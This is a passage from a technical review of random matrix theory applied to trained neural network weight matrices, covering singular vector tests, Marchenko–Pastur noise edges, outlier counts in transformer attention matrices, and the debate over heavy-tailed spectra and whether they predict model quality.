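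The fourth prediction is that the singular vectors of an isotropic Gaussian matrix point in random directions, so the m entries of each vector look like Gaussian draws with standard deviation 1/√m. Thamm and colleagues compared the entries of each vector with this distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. As with single weights, this test is barely affected by a few extreme entries, so they also summed the fourth powers of the entries, which gives about 3/m for a random vector and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry.

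In AlexNet, VGG19 and both fully connected networks, the vectors with small and intermediate singular values looked random, and only those with large singular values clearly deviated. In the small convolutional network, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated, but this result is less reliable because the matrix has a rank of only 300. The vectors with the smallest singular values were also non-random in a version of the 512-unit network whose weights had moved unusually far from their starting values.

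The vector test depends on the coordinates. It can miss a learned direction that draws on many hidden units to varying degrees, because the entries of such a direction can look Gaussian. The test also ignores the order of the entries, so a smooth image pattern in the first layer would fail only if the histogram of its entries did not look Gaussian.

### Why a random-looking spectrum can contain learned structure

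The agreement of the gaps is the least informative of the four results, because a very wide range of matrices have nearly the same gap distribution. *Universality of random matrices with correlated entries* (2016) proves that the gaps of certain large symmetric matrices with correlated entries match those of a Gaussian matrix. *Convergence of local statistics of Dyson Brownian motion* (2015) proves a similar result for the sum of a fixed matrix and a Gaussian one. *The matrix Dyson equation and its applications for random matrices* (2019) explains that this proof needs randomness only in the Gaussian part. The fixed part can therefore have almost any structure.

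A trained weight matrix is also a sum of random initial weights and the changes made by training. The theorem does not apply directly, because those changes depend on the initial weights and weight matrices are not symmetric. But it suggests that the gaps between singular values would look like those of a random matrix almost regardless of what the network had learned. The test mainly detects matrices that break up into separate parts. Thamm and colleagues checked that a random diagonal matrix, whose singular values are independent, has the gap distribution expected of independent values. A layer that had split into several unconnected blocks would also fail the test, because singular values from different blocks do not repel each other.

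Training can change the density without clearly changing the gaps. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, trained a small language model, a transformer with about 210,000 parameters, at least 50 times and followed its 64-by-16 key matrices. After 5,000 training steps, the gaps in the first layer still agreed well with the Wigner surmise, but the density no longer followed the Marchenko–Pastur law, and 15–25% of it had moved into a tail above the fitted bulk.

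Thamm and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of all four tests. If a network learns to copy a random network perfectly, as in the earlier example, its weights still look random. Whether the tests can locate what a network has learned therefore depends on the task. Thamm and colleagues argue that the tests work well for image classification because the learned rule fits into a low-rank matrix, which stands out from the random bulk.

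Even in image classification, the tests can miss learned structure if training changes the weights only slightly. Thamm and colleagues trained a 512-unit network this way, and it classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for their typically trained network. The spectrum and singular vectors of its second hidden layer looked almost exactly random. But when they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something.

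The earlier result on added components explains how this is possible. In a 512-by-512 Gaussian matrix scaled so that the bulk ends at 2, an added component of strength 1 produces no outlier. Its Frobenius norm is 4.4% of the random matrix's (1 compared with √512). Ten such components in different directions would change the weights by 14% without producing an outlier.

Thamm and colleagues suggest subtracting the initial weights from the trained weights and analysing the difference. In the network that had barely changed, the difference matrix had a random bulk and some large singular values whose singular vectors were clearly non-random. This method requires the initial weights, which developers of large models rarely publish.

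### Estimating where the noise ends

Counting outliers requires an upper limit on the singular values that noise alone would produce. The usual model treats a trained matrix as the sum of a learned part with few directions and independent noise with variance σ². *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* notes that the shape of the matrix is fixed in practice, so σ alone determines the upper limit, called the Marchenko–Pastur edge. After training, σ is no longer known.

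The simplest estimate is the variance of all the weights, but this includes the learned part, so it places the edge of the bulk too high. If the learned part accounts for 30% of the sum of squares, the estimated edge is about 20% above the true one, and any outliers between the two are mistaken for part of the bulk.

Gavish and Donoho instead use the median singular value, which hardly changes when a few others become very large. To estimate σ, they divide it by the median that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for σ = 1. The edge then lies at 2.48 times the median singular value in a square matrix and at 1.57 times in a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix, whose singular values are closer together. The method works as long as the typical singular value still comes from noise.

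*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compared two other estimates on the same trained networks. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to the middle of the ranked spectrum. Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve and fits the law to the sum of the curves. The table gives the number of outliers found with each.

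| Layer | Dataset | Singular values | Outliers, BEMA | Outliers, broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, layer 1 | MNIST | 1,024 | 51 | 47 |
| Fully connected network, layer 1 | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 226 | 260 |
| Fully connected network, layer 2 | CIFAR-10 | 512 | 95 | 112 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 138 | 117 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 10 | 10 |

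Neither method consistently finds more outliers. The two differ most on CIFAR-10, where the spectra fit the Marchenko–Pastur law less well and many singular values lie close to the edge. In AlexNet, about ten singular values are well separated from the rest, and both methods find them. There are also ten image classes, but Nishikawa and colleagues do not test whether the two numbers are related.

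The largest singular value of pure noise also fluctuates, so *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* recommends adding an allowance to the edge. Nishikawa and colleagues set theirs so that pure noise would exceed the threshold in 10% of cases. For a 512-by-512 matrix, this raises the edge by only about 0.2%, and errors in the estimate of σ affect the threshold far more.

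All these methods assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. Suppose the weights in a large square matrix are independent and Gaussian, but half the rows have variance 0.2 and half have 1.8, as in the earlier examples. The average variance is 1, so the usual formula gives an edge of 2√N. The true edge is 2.31√N, and about 4% of the singular values lie between the two. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, nearly 180 singular values would therefore look like outliers even though the weights are uncorrelated.

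### Differences between the matrices of a transformer

Weight matrices from the same transformer can differ greatly in how well the Marchenko-Pastur law fits their singular values. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) shows two matrices from a trained image transformer, ViT-B/16. The law fitted one almost perfectly, with 99.73% of the singular values in the fitted bulk, and the other poorly, with only 73%.

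In language models, the outliers depend on the function of the matrix. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that the query matrices of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, averaged over all layers. In block 10 of Pythia and Llama (a block is one attention layer with its feed-forward layer), the query, key and value matrices all had outliers above the bulk, while the attention-output matrices had none. Staats and colleagues set the edge of the bulk using the variance of all the weights, which tends to hide outliers. The outliers they found are therefore unlikely to result from an edge set too low, though unequal row scales could still produce some.

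The feed-forward matrices also had outliers below the bulk. This is possible only in matrices that are not square, because the Marchenko–Pastur range of a square matrix starts at zero. In a 1,024-by-4,096 matrix, the range runs from 32σ to 96σ, so singular values can fall well below it. Pythia's two feed-forward matrices had outliers at both ends. In Llama, which has three feed-forward matrices per block, the one that produces the layer's output had no small outliers. Llama's key and value matrices, which are also not square, had small outliers.

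To check whether the outliers reflect what the model has learned, Staats and colleagues ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the inputs to each layer. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which those inputs vary independently. They measured the overlap of each singular vector of the weights with these directions as its largest dot product with any eigenvector. In a feed-forward matrix of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and was much smaller inside the bulk. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically reach about 0.11. This suggests that the outliers are related to the text that the model processes, whether they come from correlated weights or unequal scales.

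The outliers appeared at different times. After 1,000 training steps, the vectors with large singular values overlapped with the inputs in every type of matrix in Pythia's block 10. This overlap later grew in the query, key and value matrices and disappeared from the attention-output matrix. In the feed-forward matrices, the vectors with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the inputs only late in training.

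The number of large singular values in Pythia's value matrix also varied with depth, with many more in block 20 than in block 2. Staats and colleagues attribute this to stronger gradients near the output. The attention-output matrix was not random in block 15, where the singular vectors with the largest singular values did overlap with the inputs.

### Outlier counts in eleven transformers

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) found far more outliers in a broader survey, *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, which covered the attention matrices of 11 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, OPT, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3 families. In LLaMA-2-7B, they counted an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix.

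Most of these are probably not outliers, because the threshold is too low. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. The standard formula for the upper edge multiplies this variance by (1 + √γ)², which gives a threshold of 1.41 times the median singular value for a square matrix. The correct edge for noise is 2.48 times the median. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is approximate but expect it to differ only slightly from the exact one.

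The table compares some of their averages with the values the same threshold would give for pure noise. The last two columns give the outliers' share of the sum of squared singular values.

| Matrix | Shape | Outliers reported | Outliers in pure noise | Share reported | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
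| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 140 | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 140 | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 16% | 15% |

The comparison undermines one of the survey's main conclusions. LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are smaller. Dewage and colleagues found far fewer outliers in these value matrices and concluded that grouped-query attention leaves them less clearly structured. The count fell from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, a factor of about six, but for pure noise the change in shape alone would reduce it by a factor of nine.

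Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are safer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query and key matrices had more outliers than the value and attention-output matrices. In LLaMA-3-8B, the key matrices had more than the value matrices. Both results agree with Staats and colleagues, who found that query matrices depart further from randomness than attention-output matrices.

The attention-output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B had 1,490 outliers, well above the noise value of 1,290, but Staats and colleagues found none in block 10 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The two results may be compatible. If training shrinks many small singular values, the median falls and lowers the threshold, so the count rises even though no singular value has passed the true edge.

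The evidence on depth also conflicts. Dewage and colleagues report that the outliers' share of the sum of squares decreases from early to late layers, but in Pythia the later block had more large singular values. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so neither trend is well established.

Some of the real outliers probably come from columns with unusually large norms, since one such column can be enough to produce a large singular value. Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to that vector. The vector's coordinates have the same meaning in every layer, unlike the hidden units inside a layer, so researchers can compare columns across layers. Dewage and colleagues looked for columns with a norm more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA-2-7B, 52 coordinates had such columns in the key matrices of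 at least three layers, and one had them in the query matrices of all 32 layers.

### Adaptation that leaves the singular values alone

Developers often continue training a language model on specialised text, such as mathematics or code. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) compared models with the OLMo 2 architecture and 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters before and after such training, typically on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models improved on tests in the new subject, but their singular values hardly changed.

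Borodin and colleagues confirmed this by restoring the old singular values in the adapted matrices while keeping the new singular vectors. The models performed just as well, so what they had learned during adaptation was in the directions of the singular vectors, which no test of the singular values can detect.

The initial training changed the singular values considerably. Borodin and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 400 billion tokens and examined the matrices of individual attention heads. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra had a smooth tail. From about 100 billion tokens onward, they also had separate outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a simple power law describes well.

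During adaptation, the singular vectors that changed most belonged to singular values in or near these peaks. Part of this pattern may arise because a small change to a matrix mixes two singular vectors roughly in inverse proportion to the gap between their singular values. The gaps in a narrow peak are small, so even a random change would rotate those vectors more than others. Adding random noise of the same size as the adaptation would show how much of the rotation this effect causes. The effect could not easily explain why some heads changed strongly for mathematics but not for ordinary text, a difference that was much clearer in models with longer initial training.

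## Whether the largest singular values follow a power law

Counting outliers assumes that the bulk of a spectrum has an edge. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney argue that the weight matrices of large, well-trained networks have no such edge. They claim that the eigenvalues thin out gradually, following a power law, and that the heaviness of the tail correlates with the network's performance. These two claims need separate evidence, because the exponent fitted to a tail could be a useful summary even if the tail isn't a power law. Most of the large matrices that researchers have tested so far fail a strict test for a power law. Measures based on the spectrum do track model quality in some comparisons, but the shape and size of the matrices could explain part of the relationship.

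Throughout this section, the spectrum is the set of eigenvalues λ of W^T W, which are the squared singular values.

### The case for heavy tails

Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from fitting noise in its training data, such as a penalty on large weights. Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation is that training has this effect by itself, and that the effect is visible in the spectrum of the weight matrix. They treat a trained matrix as noise plus signal and distinguish six phases as the signal grows.

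| Phase | Spectrum | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko–Pastur law fits throughout | Too weak to show |
| Bleeding-out | A small excess just above the edge | Moderate |
| Bulk plus spikes | Clear outliers beyond an intact bulk | Strong, in a few directions |
| Bulk decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Spread over many directions |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge, and a power law or truncated power law | Much larger than the noise |
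| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Over-regularised |

Small and old networks stop at the third phase. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier designed in the 1990s, to a test accuracy of 99.25%. One of its fully connected layers has 500 eigenvalues, with a bulk that ends near 3.5 and outliers that reach about 25. In contrast, they found no good Marchenko–Pastur fit for AlexNet's 4,096-by-4,096 layer, even when they adjusted both the variance and the aspect ratio. Nearly all the other large image and language networks they examined resembled AlexNet.

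Their best evidence comes from training a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with batch sizes from 500 down to 2. As batch size fell, the spectra of the fully connected layers moved from random-like to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose. The architecture and data stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. But a batch size of 2 also means 250 times as many weight updates per epoch as a batch size of 500. The experiment shows that heavy tails and accuracy can rise together, but not that one causes the other.

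The reason to expect a power law comes from physics, where strongly correlated systems often have structure at every scale. If the same is true of a weight matrix, no threshold can separate signal from noise. Martin and Mahoney model such a matrix with a random matrix whose entries are independent and heavy-tailed, with a density that falls as x^(−1−μ). They stress that the trained weights themselves need not be heavy-tailed. With μ = 2.5, the random matrix's spectrum was much like that of AlexNet's last layer, although it approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law as the random matrix grows.

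### How the exponent is estimated

A power-law tail has a density proportional to λ^(−α) above some starting point λ_min. Martin and Mahoney estimated α with a method by Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman. For each possible λ_min, the method finds the α that makes the n eigenvalues above it most probable. Without an upper limit on the tail, this is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

The fitting procedure then keeps the λ_min that gives the smallest KS distance between the data and the fit. Martin and Mahoney also cut off the fitted power law at the largest observed eigenvalue. They compared the result with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law, which is a power law multiplied by e^(−cλ).

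When they checked the method on random matrices with heavy-tailed entries, it recovered the theoretical exponent, 1 + μ/2, for μ below 2. It deviated substantially for μ between 2 and 4 and gave no reliable result above 4. They therefore trust fitted exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5.

In 32 fully connected layers from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, α ranged from 1.95 to 3.57, except in two InceptionV3 layers, where it was 4.48 and 5.26. Across a larger set that included language-processing networks, more than 80% of layers had an α between 2 and 4. Martin and Mahoney find it remarkable that such different architectures and tasks give such similar values.

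The power law or its truncated version fitted better than the other candidates in all 32 layers, and the truncated version fitted best in 10 of them. Its exponential factor gives the spectrum a characteristic size, which a spectrum with structure at every scale should not have. The truncated version's better fit in those 10 layers is only weak evidence against a power law, however, because the spectrum of any finite matrix ends at a largest eigenvalue.

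### The Hill estimator and eight matrices

The Hill estimator applies the formula for α to the k largest eigenvalues, using the next one down as the starting point:

H(k) = k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₖ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to k.

H(k) estimates α − 1. If the tail is a power law, the graph of H(k) is flat over a wide range of k. For other tails, H(k) keeps drifting as k changes.

Suppose the eigenvalues decay exponentially with rank, with the i-th largest proportional to e^(−i/20). Then H(k) is 40/(k + 1), and the estimate of α is about 4.6 from the ten largest eigenvalues, 2.9 from the twenty largest, and 2.0 from the forty largest. Any of these values would be plausible for a trained layer, and only the change in α with k shows that the tail has no fixed exponent.

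Thamm and colleagues estimated the exponent locally. They plotted the cumulative distribution of the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, measured the slope between neighbouring eigenvalues, and averaged it over a window of 20. They found no convincing range of constant slope in their fully connected networks, their small convolutional network or AlexNet. In the last layer of VGG19, the estimate of α − 1 was about 1 for intermediate eigenvalues but about 2 for the largest ones. The value fitted to the whole tail, α = 2.07, therefore fits the intermediate eigenvalues but not the largest.

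They also tested whether the best-fitting power law fit the eigenvalues well enough. For each matrix, they generated 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted law and fitted a new power law to each. The p-value is the share of samples that fit at least as badly as the real eigenvalues. They rejected the power law if the p-value was below 0.05 or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better.

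| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Fitted α | p-value | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, second layer | 300 | 2.14 | 0.963 | not rejected |
| Fully connected network, second layer | 512 | 2.51 | 0.002 | rejected |
| AlexNet, last layer | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.999 | not rejected |
| VGG19, last layer | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.059 | rejected (truncated fits better) |
| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0004 | rejected |
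| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0004 | rejected |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.001 | rejected |
| VGG19, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0007 | rejected |

For all six layers of AlexNet and VGG19, these exponents match Martin and Mahoney's to the second decimal place. The two groups therefore agree on which power law fits best but disagree on whether it fits well. Martin and Mahoney reported KS distances between 0.019 and 0.053 for these layers, which looks close on a graph, but with thousands of eigenvalues, chance alone would produce a smaller distance. All four matrices with 4,096 eigenvalues fail the test, partly because even small departures are detectable in a large sample. The failures show that the tails aren't exact power laws, but a power law may still be a fair approximation over part of the range.

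The p-values also assume that the eigenvalues are independent. If eigenvalues in the tail repel each other, as those of a random matrix do, they should be more evenly spaced than independent samples and fit the correct law unusually well. The rejections would then be stronger evidence against a power law than they appear, and the p-value of 0.999 for AlexNet's last layer may reflect even spacing more than a true power law.

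### Why short tails fit several laws

A tail with few eigenvalues covers a narrow range. If α is 3 and the tail contains 50 eigenvalues, the largest is typically about seven times the smallest. The standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n for a tail of n eigenvalues, or 0.28 in this case.

Over such a range, a power law is hard to distinguish from a log-normal, in which the logarithms of the eigenvalues are normally distributed. If a log-normal is cut off below the peak of the distribution of its logarithms, and its width is chosen so that the formula above also gives an α of 3, its cumulative distribution differs from the power law's by at most 8 percentage points. With 50 eigenvalues, a KS test can reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more. With 2,000 eigenvalues, it could detect a difference of 2.4 points and would easily tell the two laws apart.

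This may be why a power law remains plausible for some small matrices but for none of the large ones. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept the statistical point and note that log-normals and truncated power laws can be empirically indistinguishable from power laws. A fair report of a test would therefore give the number of eigenvalues in the tail and the alternatives the test could have ruled out.

### A learned covariance

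One alternative explains broad spectra without any power law. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that the units of a trained layer are random draws from a common distribution, whose form training has learned. In the Gaussian version of their rainbow model, a weight matrix with one row per unit is

W = G C^(1/2),

where G is an isotropic Gaussian matrix and C is the learned covariance across rows. Each row is then an independent Gaussian vector with covariance C. The name refers to colour, since engineers call uncorrelated noise "white" and correlated noise "coloured".

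Like the channel covariances described earlier, the covariances from two training runs match only after a rotation aligns the previous layer's activations. In the model, each layer therefore has one covariance, shared by all training runs, and a rotation that depends on the run.

The spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law if C is the identity, but becomes broad if a few directions of C have much more variance than the rest, even though G is pure noise. The eigenvalues of the learned covariances fell roughly exponentially with rank, as in the Hill estimator example above, so the covariances are close to low-rank.

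The model can be tested directly by whitening W by C^(−1/2), which should leave only G. Before whitening, more than 25% of the eigenvalues in the deepest of three layers lay outside the range for a random matrix. After whitening, the shares outside that range in the three layers were only 2%, 4% and 8%. The covariance therefore explained most of the apparent departure from randomness.

The strength of this test depends on which data are used to estimate C. Whitening a matrix by the covariance of its own rows makes all its eigenvalues equal for any weights, so a good result would be uninformative. The estimate therefore needs outside information, such as rotated weights from other training runs. Even a perfect result would not prove that the weights are Gaussian, since matrices with other kinds of independent entries follow the same law.

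Guth and colleagues established the Gaussian version for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed wavelets as its spatial filters. These filters respond to edges and textures, and training changes only the weights between channels. Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian version too restrictive to describe all trained networks. Their result shows that a broad spectrum can arise without a power law, but not that the spectra of AlexNet or a language model arise this way.

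### Heavy-tailed spectra from ordinary weights

Hodgkinson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, set out to derive broad spectra without the independent heavy-tailed entries of Martin and Mahoney's stand-in.

They describe training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the initial distribution of the parameters. A "temperature" sets the balance, and it falls as training proceeds. They then work out the probability of the network's features, the activations that feed its last layer. If M is the matrix of inner products between the features of different training examples, its density after training is proportional to

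(det M)^(−a) exp(−b tr(ΣM⁻¹)) π(M),

where π is the density before training, Σ describes how the labels vary together, and a and b are positive constants.

The joint density of the N eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for every pair, so two eigenvalues are unlikely to lie close together. For a symmetric matrix without special structure, κ equals N. Structure in the eigenvectors weakens this repulsion, and for a diagonal matrix κ is zero. In an intermediate case, where the eigenvectors are products of vectors of length m and vectors of length n, the best-fitting κ is about n/m + m/n. For m = 10 and n = 1,000, that is about 100, compared with 10,000 for an unstructured matrix of the same size.

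As the matrix grows, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law if κ grows without limit. If κ stays finite, the spectrum instead approaches the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model, which has no upper edge. At a fixed average eigenvalue, a smaller κ gives a broader spectrum. Hodgkinson and colleagues fitted this model by eye to spectra from the small AlexNet trained with different batch sizes. They used κ = 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001 for the three spectra that departed most from the Marchenko–Pastur law. They also needed a separate covariance to account for isolated outliers, which gives the model considerable freedom.

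Hodgkinson and colleagues also argue against the popular view that heavy-tailed spectra simply reflect the data. The covariances of large image and text datasets often have power-law spectra, which training could pass on to the network. But if this were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data should have the same exponent, and they don't. The data could still be the main source, because in some later theoretical models the architecture can change an exponent that originates in the data.

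The model predicts a true power law for the features but not for the weights. For large λ, the density of a weight matrix's eigenvalues is proportional to

λ^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) e^(−βλ),

where γ is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer side and β sets the scale. The exponential factor eventually dominates. When κ is close to zero, the density is nearly e^(−βλ)/λ, and its slope on logarithmic axes steepens steadily. The local exponent is 2 at λ = 1/β, 3 at 2/β and 4 at 3/β. Fitted exponents between 2 and 4 are then what one would find in different parts of a single curve.

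In this limit, the two models also give similar spectra. If the eigenvalues of a covariance decay exponentially with rank, their density is proportional to 1/λ up to the largest eigenvalue and zero beyond it. The High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur density has the same 1/λ factor but falls off gradually at large λ. The two models explain the spectrum differently, but neither gives the weights a power law with an exponent between 2 and 4.

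### The effect of matrix shape

The fitted exponent also depends on the shape of the matrix. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the ratio of rows to columns biases estimates of how heavy the tail is, so comparisons between layers of different shapes can be misleading.

Pure noise shows how large this bias can be. If we apply the formula for α to the larger half of a random matrix's eigenvalues, with the median as λ_min, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an α of about 2.1 for a large square matrix and about 3.5 for one four times as long as it is wide. Neither matrix has a heavy tail, yet both values fall within the range that Martin and Mahoney report for trained layers. Their method chooses λ_min differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The spectra of AlexNet clearly aren't noise, but an exponent between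 2 and 4 is not by itself evidence of learning.

Martin and Mahoney's own results may contain an example. They fitted power laws to the last layers of four DenseNet image classifiers. These layers all have 1,000 outputs but different numbers of inputs.

| Network | Shape of last layer | Longer side / shorter side | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 × 1,024 | 1.02 | 3.32 |
| DenseNet-169 | 1,000 × 1,664 | 1.66 | 3.38 |
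| DenseNet-201 | 1,000 × 1,920 | 1.92 | 3.41 |
| DenseNet-161 | 1,000 × 2,208 | 2.21 | 3.45 |

The exponent rises with the aspect ratio, as it would under a shape bias. The differences are small, though, and four networks are too few to rule out other causes.

Hu and colleagues correct the bias by analysing submatrices with a fixed aspect ratio, cut from each weight matrix. They used the corrected estimates to choose training settings for individual layers and to decide how much of each layer of a language model to prune. The correction improved results in these and other applications, which supports the practical value of spectral measurements. It also means that some earlier differences between exponents were due to differences in matrix shape.

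### Does the exponent predict quality?

Thamm and colleagues regard the exponent as a heuristic description of a spectrum, not a real property of its tail. The main argument for still using it is that it seems to predict, without any access to a network's data, how well the network performs.

Much of this argument rests on a 2021 study by Martin, Tongsu Peng and Mahoney. According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), they averaged several measures over the layers of image networks and found that these strongly predicted quality within groups of related models. Two of the measures, the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue, do not involve α. A third multiplies α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The success of these measures is therefore evidence about the size of the weights as well as the shape of the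 tail.

The restriction to related models matters because, in the 2018 results, the last layers of the ResNets have exponents between 3.34 and 3.57, higher than most layers of AlexNet, although ResNets are much more accurate. Even among the ResNets, α is lower for the 18-layer network (3.34) than for the far more accurate 152-layer one (3.52). A smaller exponent in one layer is therefore not a reliable sign of a better network. These figures cover only the last layer of each network, so they do not refute a measure that averages over all layers.

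The evidence from language models is mixed. Borodin and colleagues found that the feed-forward matrices of their 1-billion-parameter models already had a power-law tail after 20 billion tokens of training. With more training, the models improved, but the power law fitted their spectra less and less well. They conclude that forming such a tail is necessary for better performance but not sufficient. Their observations support the claim that it is necessary less strongly, because all their models formed the tail and they had no model without one for comparison.

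They also asked whether the exponent α could identify important attention heads. After adapting a model to mathematics, they restored its heads one by one to their earlier state and measured how fast accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell. Ordering the heads by α, or by how well a power law fitted, worked about as well as a random order. This suggests that the exponent carries little information about the importance of single heads within a model, which is a separate question from whether it can rank whole models.

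### A free energy from the last layer

Wilson, Mahoney and colleagues try to explain statistically why spectra predict model quality. They start from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of how well a model suits its data. For a network, they define this as the probability of the training labels when the features are fixed and the last layer's weights are drawn from an isotropic Gaussian. Good features make the correct labels likely. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better.

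Computing it normally requires the training data. But if the last layer fits the training labels exactly, using the smallest possible weights, then its weights are determined by the features and the labels. Wilson and colleagues use this relation to eliminate the features. For a last-layer matrix W with m outputs, and up to terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data, the free energy becomes

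F = (r/2m) tr(W^T W) − (1/2m) log det(W^T W) + ½ log(2π/r),

where r sets how strongly the Gaussian prior favours small weights. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises eigenvalues close to zero.

The value of r that minimises F is m/tr(W^T W), which is one divided by the average eigenvalue. With this choice, F is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they spread out. So the measure favours an even spectrum in the last layer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier tails mean better models.

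Wilson and colleagues tested the measure on three groups of models.

| Models | Accuracy measure | Rank correlation with F |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers from the torchvision library | ImageNet, correct label among the top five | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models, 2 to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | −0.77 |

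All three correlations have the expected sign, and for the image classifiers F predicted accuracy much better than the older heavy-tail measures did. The language-model results are weak on their own. With only six models, a random ranking would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.66 about 17% of the time and at least as strong as −0.77 about 10% of the time. Larger models in the same family usually perform better, so the number of parameters is an obvious competing predictor. The language models also have more outputs than features, which requires a variant of the formula. Wilson and colleagues say this variant cannot strictly compare models with different numbers of features.

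Matrix shape may also explain part of the correlation for the image classifiers. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random last layer with the shape of DenseNet-121's would have a spread term of about 0.46. A random layer with the shape of ResNet-50's, which has twice as many features for the same 1,000 outputs, would have one of about 0.15. Wider networks therefore have a lower F even before training. Subtracting the value for a random matrix of the same shape would show how much of the correlation is due to training.

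The measure did not correlate with accuracy in image classifiers that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) before the last layer. It also failed in vision transformers. The older heavy-tail measures did no better on these models.

Wilson and colleagues also followed two ResNet-50 networks through 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlations between the free energy F and the test error were 0.93 and 0.98. But they had set r from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. If the spectrum keeps its shape, F is lowest when the average eigenvalue equals 1/r, so this choice of r puts the minimum of F at that same epoch. When they recalculated r at every epoch, without using the test error, the correlation was poor. They acknowledge that having to tune r afterwards is a limitation.

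Their heavy-tail explanation has the same problem. Using the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model, they define heaviness as κ/β and prove that F has a minimum at one value of this ratio. In the two ResNets, the test error was lowest near the predicted value. But in that model κ/β is proportional to the average eigenvalue, apart from a correction for the gap between the smallest eigenvalue and zero. The optimal heaviness is therefore mainly an optimal size of the weights, and the choice of r had already determined its value.

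In Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the ratio reached its predicted optimum early in training, and κ then kept rising while the test error fell. At a fixed average eigenvalue, a larger κ means a narrower spectrum, closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. In Wilson and colleagues' fits, then, the last layers of these models became less heavy-tailed as the models improved.

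## Tests that remove or resample parts of the trained weights

To find out which features of the trained weights a network's performance depends on, researchers change the weights and measure performance again. Spectra and histograms cannot show this because they only describe the weights. Researchers either delete part of a weight matrix, usually by setting some singular values to zero, or keep one statistic, such as the covariance, and redraw everything else at random. In small image classifiers, a few directions with large singular values account for nearly all of the accuracy. Large singular values matter most in language models too, but in some matrices the smallest ones matter more than those in the middle.

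### What deletion does to a layer

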